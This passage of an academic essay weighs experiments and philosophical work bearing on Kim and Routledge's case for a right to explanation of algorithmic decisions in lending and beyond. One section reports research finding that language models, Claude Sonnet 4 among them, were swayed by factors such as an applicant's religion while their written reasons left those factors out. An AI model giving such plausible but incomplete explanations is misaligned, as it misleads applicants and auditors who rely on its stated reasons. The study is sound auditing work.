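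Approved applicants gave higher ratings than rejected ones, whatever the explanation. Approved applicants who saw a decision tree, a chart of the rules leading to the result, gave lower ratings than those who saw no explanation, perhaps because the system looked too simple. Rejected applicants rated the explanation of a neural network as more intuitive and fair than no explanation only if it covered both the average applicant (a global explanation) and their own case (a local one). Computer scientists use "global" and "local" for what Kim and Routledge call "generic" and "specific", so this result somewhat supports their view that people need both.

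However, the ratings measure how people reacted to an explanation, not what they learned from it. Lu and colleagues also offer their findings to managers as a guide to increasing trust and adoption. A company could follow that guide and gain trust it does not deserve, whereas Kim and Routledge's later argument requires trust to be reasonable.

### Whether explanations make trust better founded

Recent experiments have tested this by showing people explanations of models that the researchers knew to be unfair. Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, about a model that recommended whether to grant loans. The model favoured men because it had learned from census data in which far more men than women qualified. Each participant saw seven cases with explanations in a single format, such as SHAP or LIME. One case compared a man and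 a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

Participants who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of -0.28) because they noticed its bias. Kim and Routledge would hope for this result, since the model did not deserve trust. In follow-up experiments, stating each input's effect helped people detect the bias, and making the model fairer raised their trust.

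Other results are less encouraging. Trust also rose, though by less, when the researchers changed the display so that people noticed less bias in the same model. Of the six formats in the main survey, participants most trusted a set of graphs showing how the output varies with each input, which was the second worst for comprehension. A company that chose its format by customers' reactions might well choose that one. People's sense of how well they understood correlated only loosely (0.33) with how well they did, which is another reason to be cautious about ratings like those of Lu and colleagues. Sex was also one of the five inputs displayed, and the bias would have been much harder to see if the model had discriminated through a proxy for sex.

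Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, produced the opposite effect. They built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%). The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups. The first saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

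Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the first group. Those who saw more than the minimum rated the model as fairer with respect to race. Differences in perceived gender bias and overall ethics were not significant, and the groups were small. Participants were also judging other people's prospects, so they had less reason to be suspicious than a rejected candidate would.

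Researchers had already warned about misleading explanations. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues wrote about "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair, in 2019, and Kim and Routledge cite a 2020 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani on manipulating users' trust. Correll and colleagues add that a company can mislead without saying anything false. This is a serious problem for the updating right, because an untrustworthy company can easily pad an explanation with irrelevant information. Kim and Routledge require explanations to be relevant, which would rule out padding, but recipients can object only if they know what is relevant.

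### Whether companies will want explanations

Kim and Routledge suggest that companies have their own reasons to develop explainable AI. Understanding a model helps its designers avoid overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in its training data. In an IBM survey of 5,000 executives, about 60% were concerned about explaining AI decisions. Experiments by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School give reason to doubt that this interest will be enough.

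In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding whether a private American lender should approve real $10,000 loans. Rand reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026) that Chan recruited 2,512 people online. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Chan's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three explanations: a vague description of how the neural network works, the same description with a SHAP analysis of the borrower's finances, and one whose SHAP analysis also covered race and gender.

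*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Altiorem adds that people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, so these participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. But when explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

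A second experiment removed the moral conflict and still found too little demand for explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said what they would pay for an explanation. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because it would show whether the AI had misjudged the gap, but the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

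These results may not apply to banks, because the participants were online and had a dollar at stake, while real loan officers also have supervisors and discrimination law to consider. Still, the results suggest that people who profit from a prediction may prefer not to know how the AI reached it. A right to explanation could help because an applicant's request would require the company to find out.

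An AI system's output may change before it reaches the applicant. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports on a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that employees rarely pass on the output unchanged.

### Language models that state their own reasons

A language model can assess an application and write out its reasons, which could serve as a specific explanation if they include the factors that affected the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether such reasons leave some of those factors out. They used one model to suggest factors that might matter and to write pairs of applications that differed in only one factor. The model being tested then decided both applications. When the two decisions differed, the researchers checked whether the model's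 written reasoning cited the factor. They reported a hidden influence if the factor's effect was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

Researchers found that seven models from 2025 were influenced by factors they did not mention when making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan application, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the finances were identical. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. One treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive, and the other treated the same ratio as acceptable. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The effects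 are small and newer models may behave differently, but an applicant whose result depended on such a factor would receive a plausible explanation that omitted it.

A model's stated reason sometimes identifies information that would change its decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between possible answers to factual questions and state what information a rejected answer lacked. In one of the main tests, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but other tests gave mixed results. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the fact described as missing was already there.

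The method Arcuschin and colleagues used needs no access to a model's inner workings, so a company or an auditor could use it to check a stated reason before the company gives that reason to an applicant. It can detect only factors that a person or another model has selected to vary.

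## How philosophers have answered, 2022 to 2026

Philosophers have written a good deal about the right to explanation, but little of it is about Kim and Routledge, and most of it bears on their trust argument without answering it. Cheon's *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025) cites them briefly as holding two views. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's *Justifiability and AI* (2026), and Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) do not cite them. The abstracts of Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) and Cordasco and Véliz's 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* do not mention them. Even in business ethics, their own field, van Oosterum's draft textbook chapter, *Automated Technologies and Artificial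 Intelligence* (2025), explains the right using Vredenburgh's account.

Cheon attributes to Kim and Routledge a "recipient-oriented view", that algorithms should be explicable to the people their decisions affect, and a "trust-based view", that explanation is a means of increasing those people's trust in algorithms. The first description is accurate, but the second is not, because Kim and Routledge are concerned with reasonable trust in the company. Cheon then limits the trust-based view to warranted trust, which is close to what Kim and Routledge had already argued. The difference matters because Eyal's objections to basing consent on trust mostly apply to the view Cheon describes, not to theirs.

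### Self-advocacy and agency as grounds

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do and, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, argues that the limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, adapt to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, whether public or private, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders.

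One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal employment regulator that the tests were discriminatory. Most people in Behm's position do not have a parent with legal training. A bad score is evidence, but it does not help someone who does not know why an employer considers it relevant. Vredenburgh concludes that people need a "normative" explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To do better next time, they also need a causal explanation of what tends to produce the result an institution is looking for, such as repaying a loan.

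Neither of these is an explanation of one particular decision. Vredenburgh thinks that general explanations are often enough and that personalised ones would cost too much. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. The algorithm spread people's yearly income evenly across every fortnight, so people with seasonal work were sent mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

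This worked because the recipients knew their earnings were irregular and could see how the method would misjudge them. A general explanation might still mislead someone like the credit card applicant whose credit history was unusually short.

Vredenburgh accepts that few people can use even a simple explanation without help, and would give them free experts and advocates, much like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare. These advocates would also strengthen Kim and Routledge's account, because an advocate who sees many cases can check what a company says and may notice a pattern of bias.

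Trust and self-advocacy support a right to explanation in different cases. Self-advocacy supports a right to explanation from a tax authority, which the trust argument does not cover because the authority does not ask for consent. It gives little support to someone who wants to know why she sees an advertisement or what her reCAPTCHA answers helped to train, because Vredenburgh's right does not apply when the stakes are low. Both grounds apply to credit, and a critic could say that trust adds nothing there. Kim and Routledge could answer that an applicant who never intends to apply again may still want to know what the lender did with her data. They also do not make the right depend on how much explanations cost. A company that finds them too expensive can avoid owing them by not asking for the data.

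Some philosophers propose a broader ground for the right, deliberative agency, which is the ability to make plans and act on them for one's own reasons. This requires certain knowledge, sometimes including knowledge of someone else's reasons. On this view, people have a right to those reasons when the matter is important to their lives and someone else is responsible for supplying them. It makes no moral difference whether a person or a machine mainly made the decision. A doctor who phones a patient to announce heart surgery without giving a reason treats him no better than an opaque program would. No decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the data and thresholds.

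Kim and Routledge call algorithms both unique and not unique, and their argument can make sense of both claims. The need for ex post explanation arises when someone asks for consent to uses that nobody can describe. Researchers who store human tissue do this too, and algorithms are special mainly because they make the situation so common. The trust-based account and the account based on deliberative agency disagree about whether the right depends on a request for consent. If the right rests on deliberative agency, a patient has a claim to the doctor's reasons even if nobody has asked him to agree to anything.

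### Whether an opaque system has reasons to give

Taylor doubts that the explanations people want are available. On a common view in the philosophy of science, identifying something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. For example, a bank might tell a mortgage applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. But she may reasonably ask why it mattered. Loan history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may matter only because it is correlated with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis for the decision. To find out which, she needs to know the reason for the decision, and Taylor thinks an automated system no more has reasons for its decisions than a cloud has for raining.

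In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify even what made the difference to a decision. Even if explanations were available, a right to them would require far closer scrutiny of companies than anyone ever applied to bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. For instance, a system's consistently favouring the rich is enough reason to object to it. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy.

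If Taylor is right, the second premise of the trust argument is doubtful, because a company's willingness to explain reassures nobody if it has no explanation to give. The best reply is that Kim and Routledge want reasons from the company, not from the algorithm. The company chose what the model should predict and which data to train it on, and it can say why it relied on loan history. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but points out that companies often keep these secret. But companies choose that secrecy, and a right to explanation is meant to end it.

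The reply fails where the company cannot discover what made the difference. The company can then explain only why it chose to use such a system, and Kim and Routledge require a more specific explanation. But judging a system by its outcomes also misses some people who have a reason to ask for an explanation. The reCAPTCHA user who objects to military drones, for example, has suffered no bad outcome that an audit would detect.

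Babic and colleagues also want to move away from explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine a man who donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal a model's motivating reasons but produce only an approximation constructed afterwards.

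They would replace the right to explanation with a right to justification. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, he should learn why his position is fair, given factors such as his need and chance of a successful transplant. They compare this to an appeal court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge.

A justification can be sound even if it had nothing to do with the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's imaginary bank refused a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of age. If the applicant's debts would also have justified a refusal, the bank could cite them and satisfy a right to justification while concealing its main reason. Kim and Routledge could not accept this, because an apology has to say what the wrongdoer did, and a user deciding whether to keep trusting a company needs to know how it really behaves.

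Babic and colleagues concede part of this point. They allow that an appeal court would consider evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. They also write that we want to know people's motivations to decide whether to trust them in future. They object that machines do not have readily discernible motivations, but the people who run companies do.

### Whether trust needs explanations

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol works, but people have trusted it for decades because they trust the clinical trials and regulators behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust. If a transparent algorithm allocated organs fairly except that it lowered the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, people who learned of this rule would trust the algorithm less.

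The sports car example is no objection to Kim and Routledge, because a patient who learns about the rule and stops trusting the hospital has used an updating explanation as they intend. The paracetamol example is a more serious objection because it suggests that institutions can provide assurance without explanations, as Kim and Routledge recognise in discussing the US Food and Drug Administration. But the tablet a patient takes next year will be the same drug that regulators approved, whereas a company may find new uses for her data.

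Karlan and Kugelberg go further and deny that there is a right to explanation in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a general explanation of a system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power should justify their decisions in terms citizens can accept. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to meet people's needs. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable matters of science policy. Occasionally only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

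This is a strong objection to the premise that explanation is "unique" in assuring people, which Kim and Routledge do not fully defend. The point about rarity is less damaging to them than to Vredenburgh. She bases the right on an interest it protects, so it matters how often explanations protect that interest. Kim and Routledge base it on a commitment the company made when it asked for consent, which still binds the company even if people seldom benefit from it.

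Karlan and Kugelberg could respond that a company commits itself only to being accountable in some way, and that an independent audit might be a better way than explaining decisions to each person. Kim and Routledge would then need another reason why the company must answer to people individually. The most promising one is that each person must still decide for herself whether to keep supplying her data, even if there is an audit.

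### Accounts that leave room for trust

Cordasco and Véliz criticise self-advocacy as a ground for a right to explanation but keep trust, legality and fairness. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone independent can check it. These requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria because they cannot fix them in advance. Choosing someone to lead a new research laboratory is plausibly such a decision, unlike issuing a parking permit. The conflict arises in human decisions and has a counterpart in AI. A general requirement to give full explanations would therefore make decisions worse, and self-advocacy alone cannot justify it.

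Vredenburgh's partial reply is that a lender can keep its complex model and explain decisions using simpler rules that are approximately true. But an approximate rule may misdescribe the case a person wants to contest, and then it is not reliable in the sense Cordasco and Véliz require.

The same conflict would affect some of the explanations Kim and Routledge ask for, since these also need to be reliable and verifiable. But much of an updating explanation has no effect on accuracy. For example, a company can tell a user which other firms bought her data without changing its model.

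Cheon argues that explanations serve different purposes for two groups, and that earlier writers were wrong to look for a single purpose and audience. In Cheon's view, people affected by decisions need explanations to have warranted trust, while decision-makers such as doctors and loan officers need them to preserve their autonomy. A doctor who does not know when a diagnostic system is unreliable, for example, cannot responsibly accept or overrule its output. The philosopher Scott Robbins had argued in 2019 that only decision-makers need explanations. He reasoned that a loan applicant who is told that her debts are too high for her income still cannot judge whether that is a good ground for refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant may need background knowledge as well, but that this does not make the explanation unnecessary.

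Cheon's account of trust is more demanding than Kim and Routledge's. It follows the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what that person expects. Software cannot respond to such a reason, so Cheon applies the idea to the whole system of people, institutions and technology, and requires it to operate "on behalf of" recipients' interests and values. That is too much to expect of a lender, whose interests conflict with those of some applicants. Kim and Routledge's demand that the lender be accountable is more realistic.

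Cheon explains more clearly than Kim and Routledge when other considerations can override the duty to explain. The duty is prima facie, so it can give way, for example, when an opaque system makes more accurate medical diagnoses. Whether such a trade-off is legitimate depends on whether the people it affects accept or consent to it. On Kim and Routledge's view, that consent would itself create a further duty to explain.

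Buijsman considers what to do while nobody can properly explain the most complex systems. He rejects some philosophers' view that an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough, because people who use an accurate system may still make inaccurate decisions. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, those with a more accurate system did worse than those with a less accurate one because they made less effort.

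Existing explanation methods have done little to solve this problem, so Buijsman requires an explanation of the final decision rather than of the AI's output. AI should therefore be used only where a person can still explain the decision. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests but does not diagnose sepsis, so the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the test results. At one health insurer, AI approves claims that score highly enough, and employees assess the rest without its help. An employee therefore makes every refusal and can explain it to the claimant.

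This arrangement would often provide what Kim and Routledge call a remedial explanation, but it does less to satisfy the updating right. Sending a claim to an employee is also a decision, and it may delay payment. If the system sent women's claims for review more often than men's, an employee's honest account of one refusal would not reveal the difference. Buijsman thinks approved claims need no explanation, since nobody wants to contest them. But a claimant whose claim was approved may still want to know whether the insurer used her medical records to train the system.
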